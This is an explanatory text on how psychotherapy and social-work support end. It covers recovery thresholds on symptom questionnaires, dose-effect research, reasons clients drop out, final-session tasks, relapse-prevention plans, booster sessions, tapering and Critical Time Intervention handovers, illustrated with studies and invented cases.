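To count as recovered, the postman must score below the cut-off for anxiety as well as depression. The service usually measures anxiety with a questionnaire called the GAD-7, on which a score of 8 or more is a clinical case and a change of 4 points is reliable. If his anxiety score has gone from 12 to 11, he has not recovered, because 11 is still above the cut-off. He has reliably improved, though, because his depression score fell by enough and his anxiety score did not reliably rise.

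Even after a score of 8, the postman could easily score 10 next week without any real change, because the typical error in a single score is about 2 points if S_diff is about 3. Four weeks in a row below 10 would be much better evidence than a single score, and his therapist can check this because the service measures symptoms at every session.

Under NHS England's *Service standards*, at least 69% of people who complete a course of treatment should improve reliably, and at least 51% should recover reliably. A course can be as short as two sessions. A service could therefore meet the standards even if nearly half of the patients who finish treatment have not reliably recovered.

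### Good scores that arrive too early

Some patients reach the thresholds before they are ready to stop. NHS England describes a trial of therapy for social anxiety disorder in which most patients had recovered on the depression and general anxiety questionnaires by the midpoint of treatment. They showed a marked drop in disability and a high recovery rate on a social anxiety questionnaire only after the full course. A therapist who looked only at the depression and general anxiety scores might have discharged them halfway.

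The general anxiety questionnaire has no items about avoiding people or places, and avoidance can keep a score low. Someone who never leaves the house has few occasions to panic. The same thing can happen in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), where a patient may report fewer intrusive memories because the treatment is working or because he now avoids the street where he was attacked. NHS England tells therapists to look at the separate answers on avoidance to find out which.

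Whether a client counts as improved can depend on which questionnaire the therapist uses. In *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features*, a small study of group therapy, four participants changed reliably on a measure of PTSD and nine on a measure of depression.

Some people, particularly those with milder depression, would have recovered during those weeks without help. Their improvement is real, but they may have learned nothing they could use the next time, and NHS England considers them at higher risk of relapse for that reason. The aim of a graduation goal is for someone to manage a problem alone, and a low symptom score measures that only indirectly.

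NHS England therefore tells services to look beyond symptoms. Every patient also fills in a scale of how far the problem interferes with work, home, leisure and relationships, and a poor score can justify more sessions even when the symptoms have gone. NHS England lists discharging patients as soon as they reach the recovery threshold among practices that may improve a service's figures but do not benefit patients. Goal attainment scores could also measure whether clients achieved what they personally wanted, but they have the weaknesses of scales that clients and therapists write for themselves. For some clients, discharge is the wrong aim whatever their scores.

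### How many sessions are enough?

If scores don't clearly show whether a client still needs help, a service might prefer a simple rule, such as twelve sessions for everyone. Whether that would be sensible depends on why some people stay in therapy longer than others.

Kenneth Howard and colleagues proposed in 1986 that therapy works rather like a drug, with sessions as the dose. They pooled data on more than 2,400 patients and estimated that about half had improved after 8 sessions and about three-quarters after 26. On this dose-effect account, every session helps, but less than the one before. The first eight sessions each raised the share of patients who had improved by an average of about six percentage points, and the next eighteen by about one and a half.

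Michael Barkham, William Stiles and colleagues think this pattern may be misleading. In their account, clients change at different speeds and stop when they have reached a good-enough level, meaning they have improved enough that they and their therapist are content to finish. The length of treatment then depends on how fast the client changes.

An invented example shows how the two accounts can fit the same data. Three clients each want to bring their distress down by 10 points. One improves by 5 points a session, one by 2 and one by 1, and each leaves on reaching 10. They finish after two, five and ten sessions. Someone who plots the average improvement of all three sees this:

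| After session | Average improvement | Added per session since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

The average curve flattens as Howard's did, even though no client's progress slowed, because the clients who improved fastest have left and no longer contribute to it.

The accounts make different predictions about people who have finished. If sessions work like doses, people who had more should have done better. *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) found the reverse among 1,472 clients who had started in the clinical range on a questionnaire of general distress. Of those who attended one session, 88% made a reliable and clinically significant improvement, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve. The correlation between number of sessions and recovery rate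 was −0.91. One session is very unlikely to help more than twelve, so presumably the people who needed only one were already improving, and many of those still attending at the twelfth were hard to help.

Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler, in *Duration of psychological therapy* (2015), repeated the test with 26,430 patients seen over twelve years at 50 British services, including general practices, university counselling centres, workplace schemes and charities. The patients had 8.3 sessions on average, and about 60% recovered by both of Jacobson and Truax's criteria. In most settings the recovery rate hardly varied with the number of sessions, and where it did, shorter treatments tended to do slightly better. *The effect of length, duration, and intensity of psychological therapy* likewise found no link between patients' gains and their number of sessions, weeks in treatment or sessions per week.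 Patients with worse scores at the start stayed longer, as expected if people stay until they feel well enough.

These studies share a weakness with much of the research on endings. Stiles and colleagues included only patients who had a planned ending and filled in a questionnaire at both the beginning and the end. This excluded anyone who stopped coming after three bad sessions, and such people are the least likely to have reached a good-enough level. The studies also didn't randomly assign patients to a length of treatment. The Sheffield researchers did, and the longer course helped their severely depressed clients more. So more sessions can help some people, even if those who have had more are no better off on average.

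The two accounts have different implications for a fixed quota of sessions. On the dose-effect account, a funder can set the quota at the point where another session adds little. In the invented example, that might be after six sessions, when one more raises the average by only a third of a point. But all of that gain goes to the slowest client, whose seventh session would help her as much as her first. The two faster clients have already left, so the quota would affect only her, ending her sessions when she has gained 6 of her 10 points.

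The example assumes that each client improves at a fixed speed, which is probably too simple. The Sheffield results suggest that a session limit can make clients improve faster, which partly makes up for the lost sessions. That is unlikely to be enough for the slowest clients, and NHS figures support this. Services that give more sessions on average get better results, and the best average for a service appears to be nine or ten. This can be true even if long-stay patients within each service do no better than short-stay ones, because a service that allows more sessions doesn't cut off patients who improve slowly. NHS England tells services not to impose an arbitrary cap and to offer up to the number of sessions in national guidelines, generally 12 to 20 for its more intensive therapies.

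### Why clients leave

The good-enough account works only if people leave because they are better. Many do, but judging by the reasons clients and therapists give, leaving is an unreliable sign of success.

In a study by Hunsley and colleagues, summarised by Rabinowitz and colleagues, 44% of clients said they had stopped because they had met their goals, while therapists gave this reason in only 25.8% of cases. If a clinic had recorded every departure as a success, even the clients' own reports would not have supported that record in more than half of cases.

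Of the same clients, 34% said that therapy was going nowhere, 30% lacked confidence in the therapist, 30% said that the therapy did not fit their idea of treatment, and 16% felt uncomfortable talking to the therapist. Other studies found similar discontent. A quarter of clients were unhappy in a study by Olivera and colleagues, and 39% reported discomfort with the service in one by Hynan. In a study by Roe and colleagues, 36.4% were dissatisfied with the therapist and 29.9% with the therapy. Clients could usually give several reasons, so these figures overlap, and the same client could report both reaching a goal and disliking the therapist.

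The other common explanation is outside circumstances, such as moving house or running out of money. Across studies, between 11% and 87% of clients gave such a reason, a range too wide to be of much use. Small studies tended to report the higher figures. Some clients probably also say they are too busy when they would rather not come back, to avoid an awkward conversation. In clinic records that Renk and Dinger examined, 35% of clients had left without giving notice or a reason.

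Therapists can misjudge endings too. In a study by Pollak and colleagues, therapists attributed endings to clients' fear of dependency in 37% of cases and fear of intimacy in 30%. They may have been right about some of these clients, but such explanations also let therapists overlook their own part in a client's decision to leave. In a separate study by Roe, 56% of therapists opposed stopping when clients proposed it.

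The client knows how her week went, while the therapist sees her for only an hour of it. But she may mistake a good month for a recovery, and the therapist has seen other clients relapse after one. Westmacott and colleagues found closer agreement between the two when the ending was mutual, as expected, since talking frankly about stopping would bring their accounts together. When they disagree, their reasons are more useful than a record that the goals were met.

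### Do people who leave early do worse?

Altmann, Thielemann and colleagues (2018), in *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, compared 584 patients in Bavaria by how their therapy ended. Of these, 389 finished as planned, 58 stopped for an "unproblematic" reason, such as a move, and 137 stopped for a reason that might reflect on the quality of the therapy, such as a poor match with the therapist.

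Depression fell by 1.22 standard deviations in patients who finished as planned, compared with 0.37 in the unproblematic group and 0.43 in the group with quality problems. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The latter two groups both made modest progress, and patients who left over a problem did no worse than those who left because of a move.

Much of the large gap could come from the way the study worked:

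- Patients who left early never filled in a final questionnaire. Altmann and colleagues used their last available score, which often dated from about the fifth session. The patients with quality problems attended 13.4 sessions on average, so any later progress, or any later decline, went unrecorded.
- The groups differed from the start. Those who left over a problem were more depressed than those who finished, and 16.8% of them were unemployed, compared with 5.4%.
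- Of the 1,449 patients who had begun therapy with their insurer's approval, 865 are missing, either because they did not respond or because they were still in treatment when the study ended. The longest therapies therefore hardly appear.
- The group with quality problems includes everyone who simply discontinued, and even patients who agreed with their therapist to stop early. Some of them may have been content.

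Altmann and colleagues adjusted for the number of sessions and the patients' starting condition, and patients who ended therapy as planned still had clearly better outcomes. But no statistical adjustment can replace the missing final scores.

Insurance records avoid that problem because they continue after a patient has left. From the year before therapy to the year after, sick leave fell by 56% among those who finished as planned, from 23 days to 10. It also fell by 43% among those who left because of a problem, from 22 days to 12, which Altmann and colleagues had not expected. The study had no untreated group for comparison, and some of the decline is probably recovery from the bad year in which people sought therapy. Still, the decline among those who left early is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who drops out has failed.

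Completing therapy does not guarantee improvement either. Mc Glanaghy, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder*, asked 47 Scottish clinicians about their most recent cases of a severe form of PTSD that follows prolonged or repeated trauma. The clinicians judged that 68 of the 79 patients who completed therapy had improved and 9 had got worse. They judged that 24 of the 39 whose therapy ended incomplete had improved, as had two of the ten who dropped out. The clinicians were rating their own work from memory and may well have been too generous, which makes the nine patients who completed therapy and got worse more striking.

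A service can at least keep track of patients who leave early by measuring them at every session. English services once measured patients only at the start and end of treatment. They missed many of those who left early and so tended to overestimate their own results, because the missing patients had usually done less well. Now that they measure at every session, they have outcome scores for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment. If a patient stops coming after session six, the service still has a score from that session, though it can't tell from the score whether he stopped because he felt better or because he had given up.

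## The last sessions: review, tapering and relapse prevention

When a therapist and client agree that the client can manage alone, they usually hold a few more sessions to go over what has changed, plan for setbacks and say goodbye. The therapist wants the client to keep the gains and to know what to do if problems return.

Rabinowitz and colleagues found only two studies that had measured how much of a therapy is spent discussing its ending. De Bosset and Styrsky found that this discussion took up about 8% of a therapy with a planned ending, and little or none of a therapy that ended in another way. Bhatia and Gelso put it at about 17%. In a course of twenty sessions, that is roughly one and a half to three and a half sessions.

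The two studies may not have counted the same thing. Bhatia and Gelso surveyed 233 American therapists and defined the ending phase as the time when therapist and client "consciously or unconsciously" work towards stopping (Bhatia, 2017, *Ending Therapy*), so a therapist could count ordinary sessions. Each therapist also reported on a client who had gone through an ending phase, so clients who vanished don't lower the average. Psychoanalytic writers describe much longer endings, from six months to two years, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found no data for or against those figures.

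### From raising the subject to saying goodbye

John Norcross and colleagues wanted to know what therapists do at the end of a successful therapy, and whether therapists from different schools do the same things. They sent experts a list of 80 possible tasks and got answers from 65, who came from six schools: psychodynamic, humanistic, cognitive behavioural, interpersonal, multicultural and integrative. *Expert Pantheoretical Advice for Psychotherapy Termination* (Greenberg, Norcross and Zimmerman, 2017) sorts the tasks they endorsed into eight groups, which together cover most of what happens in a planned ending.

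Suppose the postman whose depression score fell from 17 to 8 has since become less anxious too, and his therapist thinks he is nearly ready to stop.

Patients often feel that it is their job to bring up the end of therapy, according to two studies in the review by Rabinowitz and colleagues. Some only drop hints, as the postman might by mentioning that he nearly forgot today's appointment. Therapists can find the subject hard too. Vernon and Schweitzer (2023), in *Learning to end*, interviewed seven recently graduated Australian psychologists about clients they had been obliged to leave when their training finished. All seven had found it daunting to speak directly about the ending. One called saying goodbye "really weird and awkward", because he knew intimate things about a person he would never see again. The experts in the Norcross survey recommend that the therapist explicitly remind the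 client when the last session will be and discuss what stopping will be like.

**Reviewing the gains.** Therapist and client then look at what has improved and try to work out why. They can start with the questionnaire scores, but the postman may care more that he is playing football on Saturdays again. Knowing why he improved may help him later. If he got better after he stopped spending his afternoons in bed, he knows what to watch for next winter.

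**Crediting the client.** The experts advise therapists to credit the gains to the client's effort. If the postman thinks his therapist cured him, he has reason to feel helpless when the therapist is gone. Specific credit is more convincing than general praise. "You went to football on the two Saturdays when you least felt like it" describes something he did and could do again. The therapist shouldn't give him too much credit, since he might have recovered in those weeks without any help.

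**Rehearsing setbacks.** The experts discuss the risk of relapse openly and present problems as a normal part of life. In the rehearsal, the therapist might ask the postman to imagine a bad week in January, when he is sleeping badly, his wife is away and he has missed football twice. The therapist then asks what he would do first. If he says he would ring the therapist, they have more work to do.

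**Writing a relapse prevention plan.** They put the answers on paper, since a person who is becoming depressed again is in a poor state to work them out from scratch. The postman's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What he writes |
|---|---|
| Situations to watch | Dark mornings; a change of delivery route |
| Early signs | I stop answering my brother's messages; I go back to bed after my shift |
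| What to do first | Go to football whatever I feel like; write down the gloomy thought and check it against the facts; tell my wife |
| When to get help | I score 10 or more on the depression questionnaire two weeks running |
| Whom to contact | The therapy service or my doctor; a crisis line at once if I think about suicide |

The rule about two weeks running keeps him from sounding the alarm over one bad score, which could easily be measurement error.

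Tapering means spacing the sessions further apart. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that CBT sessions typically move to every two weeks, then to once a month, once a quarter and finally twice a year. The experts in the Norcross survey also suggest trial breaks, in which the client goes without therapy for a while and notes any problems. Both methods give the client some practice at coping alone while there is still a session left to discuss it.

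**Saying goodbye.** Therapist and client talk about how they feel about stopping, including any sense of loss or disappointment. The experts think therapists should also express some of their own feelings, such as pride in the client's progress. Vernon and Schweitzer note that therapists who focus on symptoms tend to use the ending for review and relapse prevention, whereas those who work towards insight explore the loss of the relationship to help clients understand themselves. In the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, clients expressed more positive feelings than negative ones during the ending, though those who had spent years in analysis commonly felt a real loss.

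**Agreeing how to return.** Many therapists, up to 78% in one study, tell clients that they can come back. It helps to settle whom to call, whether there is a waiting list, and whether the same therapist will be available.

### How far the experts agree

Greenberg and colleagues report substantial agreement across the six schools and suggest that trainers could turn the most widely endorsed tasks into a checklist. (A developer could turn the same list into a rubric for a chatbot.) According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the experts differed more about contact after therapy ends. The consensus was against dwelling on how rare complete success is and against comparing therapy to a journey.

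The agreement is interesting because these schools disagree about so much else. But with 65 experts across six schools, an average of about eleven each, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences between them. The experts were also giving their own view of what they do in successful therapies, and Norcross and colleagues did not ask clients whether any of it had helped. An expert who has always reviewed the gains in the final session will naturally endorse doing so, whether or not it makes a difference.

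### Endings that clients liked and disliked

Shafran, Kline and colleagues studied what happened in the final sessions of open-ended psychodynamic therapy that clients had chosen to end. They compared ten clients who said they had reached their goals with five who were dissatisfied with the therapy or the therapist.

The satisfied clients and their therapists worked on the ending together, discussing what had helped and what difficulties might lie ahead. With the dissatisfied clients, the therapists still started a review, pointed out future challenges, suggested ways to cope and expressed appreciation for the clients' work, but the clients took no active part in the review.

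A checklist of what the therapist does might therefore give both groups similar scores. A better checklist would also record what the client does, such as whether the postman can say in his own words what helped him or just nods while his therapist says it. Fifteen cases from one kind of therapy is a very small sample, but other research also finds that successful endings involve an active client. A client who has had a disappointing year of therapy has little to contribute to a celebration of it. The passive ending is then probably a result of the poor therapy, and a more skilful last session would not have fixed it.

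Bhatia and Gelso's survey has the same problem. They found a correlation of 0.30 between the success of the ending phase and the success of the whole treatment, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in outcome. The same therapist rated both, so a therapist who remembered a client fondly may have scored everything a little higher. When Bhatia and Gelso considered several aspects of the relationship together, only the working alliance (how well therapist and client agreed on the task and worked on it together) predicted the outcome.

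Endings seem to matter to clients. In interviews described by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, many clients asked about their treatment began with how it had ended, and called the ending either friendly or full of conflict. That is a good reason to end therapy kindly. Researchers would have to randomly assign clients to different kinds of ending to find out whether a well-run one also improves later health, and the studies of endings described so far did not do this.

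### How clients learn to do the work themselves

A good last session can't do much for a client who has learned nothing in the earlier ones. CBT therapists start handing the work over to clients almost immediately. *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications* (Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2005) describes how therapists teach patients from the start to "do the therapy for themselves". In cognitive therapy, the form of CBT that concentrates most on testing beliefs, patients get homework after the first session to check whether their beliefs are accurate, and the later sessions deal largely with problems that may come up after treatment.

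The postman's therapist might hand over the work gradually. In the second session, the postman says that his colleagues think he is slow. His therapist helps him write the thought down, list the evidence and plan to test it by asking a colleague how long the same route takes her. By the eighth session, he is writing down and testing such thoughts at home and bringing in the results. By the eleventh, he decides what the session should cover, and the therapist mostly asks questions. Once the sessions move to every two weeks, he holds one by himself in the week between. He sits down at the usual hour, looks back over the week, picks one problem, works through it on paper and sets himself a task.

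These self-run sessions are the closest CBT comes to directly testing a graduation goal, because they show whether the client can do the work without being prompted, which a low symptom score doesn't. Tapering and homework belong together because the longer gaps would otherwise just be weeks without therapy.

Hollon and colleagues have the impression that patients apply the skills of cognitive therapy deliberately at first, and that the skills become second nature as the underlying beliefs change. They say it remains unclear how the therapy produces its lasting effect.

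Coaches similarly aim for self-coaching, where clients learn to ask themselves the coach's questions. The newly promoted manager might notice that her coach always asks the same three things before a hard conversation: what she wants from it, what the other person is worried about, and what she will do if it goes badly. In session five the coach stops asking and waits for her to raise these questions. In session seven she describes a conversation she prepared for alone. She can then use the same method with other members of staff, including people she has never discussed with the coach.

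The manager's old habits could return, even though she has no illness to relapse into. Under a tight deadline, she may start rewriting her team's reports again. A coach can use the relapse prevention plan almost unchanged, with "I have rewritten two reports this week" as an early sign. The research on depression below cannot establish whether self-coaching lasts.

### Do the gains last after therapy?

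Hollon and colleagues compared how well people stay after cognitive therapy and after antidepressants. They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression at two American universities to three groups: 60 received sixteen weeks of cognitive therapy, 120 received medication, and 60 received a placebo for eight weeks. The placebo group was not part of the later comparison. About 58% of the patients in both treatments, 104 people in all, got substantially better, and the researchers followed them for another year.

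The 35 patients who had improved with cognitive therapy stopped treatment, but during the year they could have up to three booster sessions, which are planned contacts after therapy ends to refresh the client's skills. Of the 69 who had improved on medication, half continued to take it and half switched to identical placebo pills. Neither these patients nor their psychiatrists knew who was taking the placebo. Assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received checked all three groups for relapse, meaning a return of the depression for at least two weeks.

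| Treatment, then follow-up year | Patients followed | Relapsed within the year | Improved and stayed well, out of everyone who began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy, then stopped | 35 | 31% | 37% |
| Medication, then continued | 34 | 47% | 27% |
| Medication, then placebo | 35 | 76% | 16% |

(The percentages are statistical estimates that allow for dropouts, and the relapse rates also allow for differences between the groups.)

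People who stopped cognitive therapy relapsed much less often than people who stopped medication, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also relapsed less often than people who stayed on medication, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.20). Cognitive therapy seems to have done about as well as continued medication, although groups of 35 are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

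The 40 people who got through the year without a relapse then stopped all treatment, including booster sessions. In the second year, 5 of the 20 who had had cognitive therapy had a new episode of depression, compared with 7 of the 14 who had been on continued medication. This also favors cognitive therapy, but two or three more patients falling ill would have changed the result considerably.

As the last column of the table shows, only 37% of the people who started cognitive therapy both improved and stayed well for a year. After two years, the figure was 25%, or 15 people out of 60. The low relapse rate is good news for a therapist planning an ending with a client who has responded well, but most people who begin treatment will not both improve and stay well.

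### What the comparison with medication leaves open

Following only the patients who improve complicates the comparison. Hollon and colleagues randomly assigned patients to therapy or medication, but only those who improved went on to the second stage. The people who do well in cognitive therapy may also be people who would stay well after any treatment. The response rates were almost identical in the two treatments, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out, since the two treatments may help different kinds of people in equal numbers.

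Hollon himself later questioned whether cognitive therapy has a lasting effect at all. In *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* (2020), he notes that patients who recover with cognitive therapy are less than half as likely to relapse after treatment ends as those who recover on medication. But most episodes of depression eventually end without treatment. If medication suppresses the symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode, patients who stop taking it would relapse at an unusually high rate, and cognitive therapy would look protective even if it had no lasting effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare both groups with people who recovered without either treatment.

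Dobson, Hollon and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication*, also found more relapse among patients who had switched from medication to a placebo. This second trial makes the result more reliable, but it uses the same kind of comparison and so does not resolve Hollon's doubt.

The same applies to a newer and larger synthesis, *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues, 2024), which covers 19 randomized trials with 1,154 participants and at least a year of follow-up after treatment ended. People were 0.58 times as likely to relapse after psychotherapy as after medication (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.89). If 50 in 100 people relapsed after medication, about 29 in 100 would relapse after psychotherapy.

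Most of the individual trials were too small to show this. Only two of nine found a significant advantage for psychotherapy alone, and Voderholzer and colleagues had concerns about possible bias in every trial. Patients could also seek more treatment during the follow-up, so some of those who stayed well may have had further help.

Combining psychotherapy with medication gave a similar advantage over medication alone, with a ratio of 0.60, but one of the largest recent trials in the review found no such advantage. In that trial, DeRubeis and colleagues followed people with chronic or recurrent depression for three years. Depression returned in 76.7% of those who had received both treatments and 74.8% of those who had received only medication. For people like these, even a good course of CBT may give little protection once treatment stops.

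### How common relapse is

Someone planning an ending needs to know how many clients will become ill again, not just how CBT compares with medication. *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression* (Vittengl, Clark and colleagues, 2007) pooled 28 studies with 1,880 adults. Among people who had responded to CBT and then stopped, 29% became depressed again within a year and 54% within two years. The one-year figure is close to the 31% in the trial by Hollon and colleagues.

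A recent meta-analysis of patients in general practice, *Incidence of Major Depressive Disorder Relapse*, puts the relapse rate after CBT at 42%. The studies behind this figure varied so much that the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one service. Still, judging by all of these numbers, about half of recovered clients could be expected to relapse after therapy ends, so the postman may well need the plan for a bad January.

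These relapses do not mean that ending therapy was a mistake. Relapse rates measure whether the illness came back, and only indirectly how well the person coped with it. The postman may have an episode in two years, recognise it in the first week and get through it with the methods he learned. The studies would count this as a relapse if his symptoms were bad enough for two weeks, even though he handled the problem alone, as a graduation goal intends.

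### More sessions after the main course

Since so many people relapse, therapists could continue regular CBT sessions after clients have responded. Vittengl and colleagues also examined this approach, called continuation therapy. Compared with only assessing people, it lowered relapse by 21% by the time the continuation ended and by 29% at a later follow-up, so the benefit seems to have outlasted the extra sessions.

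Another paper, *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting*, takes from the same meta-analysis a fall in relapse from 73% to 40% over an average of about three years. (This is a bigger drop than 29%, whether one counts percentage points or proportions, so the two figures can't describe quite the same comparison.)

Compared with other active treatments, continuation CBT had a smaller advantage, between 12% and 14%. NREPP's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy For Depression and Anxiety Disorders*, a summary from an American government registry of treatments, describes the two as similar. It also notes that some of the comparisons rested on few studies, and that only about half of the studies documented whether therapists kept to the CBT method or practised it competently.

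Therapists can also offer a separate preventive course to people who have recovered. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* pooled 16 trials with 1,945 participants and found that CBT roughly halved the risk of a new episode over the first twelve months (hazard ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.72). Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which teaches people to notice gloomy thoughts without getting caught up in them, worked better than the control condition only among people with three or more earlier episodes.

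Preventive cognitive therapy helps some people with a long history of depression, but most still relapse. Among people with at least four earlier episodes, 75% of those who took a course of it became depressed again within five and a half years, compared with 95% of those who had the usual care. Most of these people would therefore benefit more from a plan for returning to treatment than from a perfect last session.

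### Booster sessions

Booster sessions require much less from the client than continuation therapy. They also fit the idea of graduation, because the client manages alone and returns only for an occasional check. *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression* (Hlynsson, Kristjánsson and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier meta-analyses in which boosters and similar programmes cut the risk of relapse by more than 20% over periods of up to two years.

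Their own trial found no benefit. The participants were Swedish adults who had completed an online treatment for depression, based either on exercise or on getting back to rewarding activities. The researchers randomly chose 119 of them to be offered eight weekly online booster sessions and did not offer the sessions to the other 143. The sessions covered relaxation, mindfulness, healthy routines, personal goals and ways to challenge negative thoughts. Interviewers who did not know who had been offered the boosters checked participants for depression every three months over the next two years.

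The groups with and without boosters relapsed at about the same rate (p = 0.65). The group without boosters did slightly better on the monthly questionnaires, though Hlynsson and colleagues doubt that the difference mattered in practice.

The trial is weaker evidence against boosters than it looks. The researchers planned for 500 participants but had 262, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Hlynsson and colleagues also report that over 95% of each group were still free of depression after two years, but only 143 of the 262 gave the final interview. People who had become depressed again may well have been less likely to answer the phone. The boosters were also eight sessions in consecutive weeks, which amounts to a second course of treatment. The postman's booster would be a single meeting in January, after he had spent three months finding out which parts of his plan worked.

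Hlynsson and colleagues cite research in which the people most interested in booster sessions had the mildest symptoms. A service that offers boosters to everyone may therefore give most of them to clients who would have stayed well anyway. It could instead contact people whose symptom scores have started to rise, but someone would have to keep measuring symptoms after therapy ends.

### Does tapering help?

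Tapering is standard advice in CBT, but there is little evidence on whether it works. Doctors taper antidepressants because stopping them can cause withdrawal symptoms. When Hollon and colleagues switched patients to placebo, they phased out the medication over four to six weeks. Voderholzer and colleagues point out that we lack comparable data on what happens when people stop psychotherapy. Perhaps an abrupt ending doesn't harm a client who is ready for it.

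In the trial by Hollon and colleagues, some therapists and patients scheduled their three booster sessions at regular intervals, such as after one, three and six months, which is effectively a taper. Others saved the sessions for a crisis. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of tapering, because each pair chose its own schedule and the reasons for that choice could also affect the outcome. For example, patients who felt shaky would probably prefer scheduled sessions.

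Longer support could be counterproductive. Patients on online CBT courses have asked for more time to practise, according to *A randomized factorial trial of internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy*, but earlier research linked flexible deadlines with poorer results. The link may only mean that struggling patients ask for extensions. Some patients may also put off the work when the end date keeps moving, as Mann and the other advocates of a fixed date would have predicted.

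A proper test of tapering would keep the number of sessions the same and change only the spacing. Half the clients might have twelve weekly sessions, while the other half have eight weekly sessions and then four more over the next four months. The researchers would need to measure both groups six months after the last session and also at a fixed time after the first, because neither measurement is a fair comparison by itself. Six months after the last session, the tapered group would have had about three extra months for the depression to lift by itself. At a fixed time after the first session, the tapered group would have had less time without therapy.

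## Moving support to other people and services

Therapists who taper their sessions expect the client to manage alone eventually, but many of the people social workers help never will. A man with schizophrenia who has lost several homes may need medication, help with money and a building with staff on call for the rest of his life. His social worker can still stop seeing him if other people take over what she did.

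Critical Time Intervention (CTI) is a method for moving support to other people and services. Clinicians in New York developed it for people with severe mental illness who had been homeless. The *Critical Time Intervention (CTI) Manual* (Herman and Conover, 2002) explains that even carefully planned housing placements often broke down, and that the risk was especially high just after someone left an institution. A CTI worker therefore supports the client for nine months after the move and hands over to others by the end. Reid and Epstein's task-centred casework also has a deadline, but a CTI worker spends much more of her time making sure other people will help.

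### Nine months in three phases

| Phase | Months | What the worker does | Typical visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition to the community | 1–3 | Goes to first appointments with the client, introduces him to new supporters, teaches practical skills | Weekly |
| Try-out | 4–6 | Watches how the client and his supporters get on, mediates, fills gaps | Every two weeks |
| Transfer of care | 7–9 | Brings everyone together, settles the long-term plan, says goodbye | Monthly |

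**Transition to the community.** Ideally the worker gets to know the client while he is still in the shelter or hospital. They pick a few priorities from five areas: psychiatric treatment, money, drugs and alcohol, housing crises and family. The problem that made him lose his last home usually comes first.

The worker then looks for people who can help with each priority. Some are professionals, such as a psychiatrist, but Herman and Conover also want her to approach people in the neighbourhood. A pharmacist might agree in advance to supply a week's medication if the client loses his. The owner of a corner shop might let him run a small account, and a brother who cooks well might give him lessons.

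Herman and Conover compare the handover to a relay race, in which both runners hold the baton until the second has a firm grip. In practice, the worker goes with the client to the new clinic instead of just giving him the address.

She also has to let him make mistakes. In one of their cases, a man called Charles left his supported residence to live with a woman who used crack cocaine. His worker told him what would probably go wrong but couldn't change his mind, so the worker persuaded the residence to keep Charles's bed free for two weeks. Within that time, someone had stolen Charles's belongings and the woman was asking for more rent. Charles moved back, and six years later he was still in the same agency's housing.

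During the try-out, the worker leaves routine matters and even some crises to the client and his supporters, and intervenes only if they can't cope. If he starts refusing a service, she has to work out why, because a client who is frightened of independence may need more contact for a while, whereas one who has outgrown the service needs a new plan and less contact.

For the transfer of care, the worker, the client and his main supporters meet one to two months before the end to agree on who will do what. This leaves them a few weeks to fix any problems. The worker and client also review the nine months and talk about parting.

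### Why contact falls on a schedule

While a worker visits every week, the client and his psychiatrist can both leave problems to her, and she can't tell whether they would manage without her. When she visits less often, they have to deal with each other, and she finds out which arrangements are weak while she still has time to fix them.

The schedule also limits how much anyone's reluctance to stop can delay the ending. CTI programmes can normally move the closing date by only two weeks in either direction. A client who is doing well keeps at least monthly contact until the end, and one who still has no job finishes on time because his supporters take over helping him find one. Programmes make an exception when a particular service is about to become available. Therapists, by contrast, often extend treatment past the planned date.

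A fixed schedule also gives a client who will miss the worker less reason to let things go wrong, because the visits don't depend on problems. Herman and Conover warn that some clients undo their progress to get more contact, and they advise workers to offer to come and see successes too, such as a club where the client has made friends.

### Checking that a transfer has held

To find out whether a transfer has worked, the worker needs to see the client and the new supporter handle a real problem without her help. A signed referral form shows only that someone sent the client to a service.

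Herman and Conover describe Frank, a 42-year-old man with schizophrenia who had repeatedly relapsed after stopping his medication. In his fifth month of CTI, he was furious that the staff of his residence gave him his benefit money in weekly instalments, because he was saving for a trip to see his son. He had also stopped washing regularly and told staff that he didn't want his medication any more.

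Frank's worker arranged a meeting with him and his case manager at the residence. She pointed out that he had saved part of every cheque, and the case manager agreed to hand over the next one in full. Frank then admitted that he had stopped taking his pills a month earlier. They had made him impotent, and he was too embarrassed to tell his psychiatrist, who hadn't asked.

The worker helped Frank practise how he might raise the subject with his psychiatrist and what he could ask, instead of ringing the psychiatrist herself. Frank then spoke to the psychiatrist, and together they found a different combination of drugs without the side effect.

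The dispute over money doesn't show that the transfer had worked, since Frank and the residence needed the worker to settle it. His talk with the psychiatrist is better evidence, because Frank asked for help, the psychiatrist responded, and the problem went away. But the worker had noticed the problem and coached him. A stronger test would be whether he reports the next side effect without prompting, and the worker has four months left to find out.

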